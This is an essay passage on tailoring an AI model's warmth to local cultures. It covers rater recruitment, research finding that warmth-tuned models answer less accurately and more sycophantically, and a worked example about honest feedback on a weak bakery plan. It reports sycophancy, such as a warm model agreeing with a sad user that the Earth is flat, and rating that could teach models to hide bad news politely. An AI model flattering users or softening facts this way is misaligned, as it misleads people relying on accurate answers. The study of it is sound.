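Local raters can catch things a settings menu can't, such as a Japanese verb ending that is too familiar. The evidence for recruiting them is indirect. Raters in different regions ranked models differently in PRISM, and the experiments on varied sampling showed that raters can teach a model much more when the answers they see really differ. The developer would have to keep local raters' scores separate by language and let them disagree with the company's taste. Raters should also judge whether a reply makes bad news clear, because judging only how pleasant it sounds could train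 the assistant to hide the news politely.

The case for using one manner everywhere is stronger than its critics tend to admit. PRISM's international raters liked a model tuned on pooled ratings, and a more humanlike manner made little difference to trust across the six countries. A single manner is also easier to check. Gârbacea takes seriously the objection that nobody could audit billions of assistants that all behave differently, but replies that developers can personalize tone while holding every assistant to the same standard of accuracy. This works only if developers can change the tone without changing the facts the assistant gives.

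### Whether warmth changes the facts

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this with five models, including GPT-4o. They had a model rewrite the assistant's replies in real conversations to be warmer without changing their content, then trained the five models on the rewritten conversations. They then asked the models questions with known answers about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

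The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the original models, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to about 11 when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathizes and agrees.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold versions of the same conversations, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. This suggests that warmth, not the extra training, made the warm models less accurate. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), reports that simply instructing two of the models to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

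The cause of the accuracy loss is still in dispute. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* attributes much of the loss in its own experiments to a change in the kind of text the model trains on rather than to the warm rewriting. The cold models do not settle this, because their replies were also more direct and concise, which could have helped accuracy. Even so, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* found that reinforcement learning aimed at empathy weakened factual recall and honesty about users' beliefs. Developers may be able to make an assistant warm without making it less accurate, but they cannot assume they have succeeded.

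### Equal candor about a weak plan

Even if a developer succeeds in putting the same facts in the warm reply to the bakery owner as in the reserved one, the warm reply could still leave the owner more optimistic about the plan. How much more depends partly on what praise usually means where the owner lives.

Say half of all business plans are sound. If advisers praise a share $s$ of the sound plans and a share $w$ of the weak ones, then an owner who hears praise should conclude that

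$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{praise}) = \frac{s}{s+w}$$

With invented numbers for two countries, the same opening has very different effects:

| | Advisers praise freely | Advisers praise sparingly |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans that receive praise | 98% | 80% |
| Weak plans that receive praise | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that a plan is sound, after praise | 55% | 80% |
| Chance that a plan is sound, after no praise | 9% | 20% |

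Where advisers praise nearly everything, "This is a great start" is mostly a greeting, and leaving it out would make a plan sound almost hopeless. The same sentence is strong evidence that the plan is good where praise is rare. An assistant is equally candid with people in both places if it gives them an equally accurate idea of the plan, which may require different words. On this view, an assistant can match local warmth and stay equally candid, and the greater danger is that it uses one country's encouraging manner with people elsewhere who take praise literally.

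The argument assumes that owners interpret an assistant as they would a local adviser. Some may think that software has no reason to be polite, and take its compliments at face value. Research on how warmth affects reliance is also inconclusive. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a warmer chatbot did not gain more acceptance but did make people perceive less risk, which is a problem for someone about to sign a lease.

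An assistant can change much of its courtesy without changing the content of its answer. A greeting, a formal verb ending or thanks for sharing the plan doesn't affect the assessment of whether the bakery will make money. Numbers also stay fairly clear when the tone changes. If the plan shows a monthly profit of $1,500 but leaves out a rent of $2,000, the assistant can say in any tone that the bakery would lose $500 a month.

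In other cases the courtesy is part of the message. "This is a strong plan" is a compliment, but it is also a judgment, and it is false if the plan is weak. "I may be wrong about the rent" can express modesty or real doubt, and the owner cannot tell which. If good manners call for only a hint, an owner who misses it never learns about the problem with the rent. Three paragraphs on the owner's love of baking and one clause on the rent will also suggest that the rent is minor, even if every sentence is true.

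In these cases the verdict should take priority over local taste. People can reasonably choose to hear bad news gently, but an owner who doesn't know the rent is missing can't choose to ignore it. Bluntness can also backfire, since an owner who feels insulted may stop reading before the useful part. A developer could therefore fix what every reply must make clear (the missing rent, the likely loss and the advice not to sign yet) and let the rest follow local manners.

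Researchers could test whether this works by giving owners in each country a reply that is warm by local standards or a plainer one, then asking them how likely the bakery is to survive its first year and whether they would sign the lease. If owners prefer the warm reply and judge the risk just as accurately, they should have it. If they judge the risk less accurately, the developer should first try stating the loss earlier and more plainly, and reduce the warmth only if that fails.
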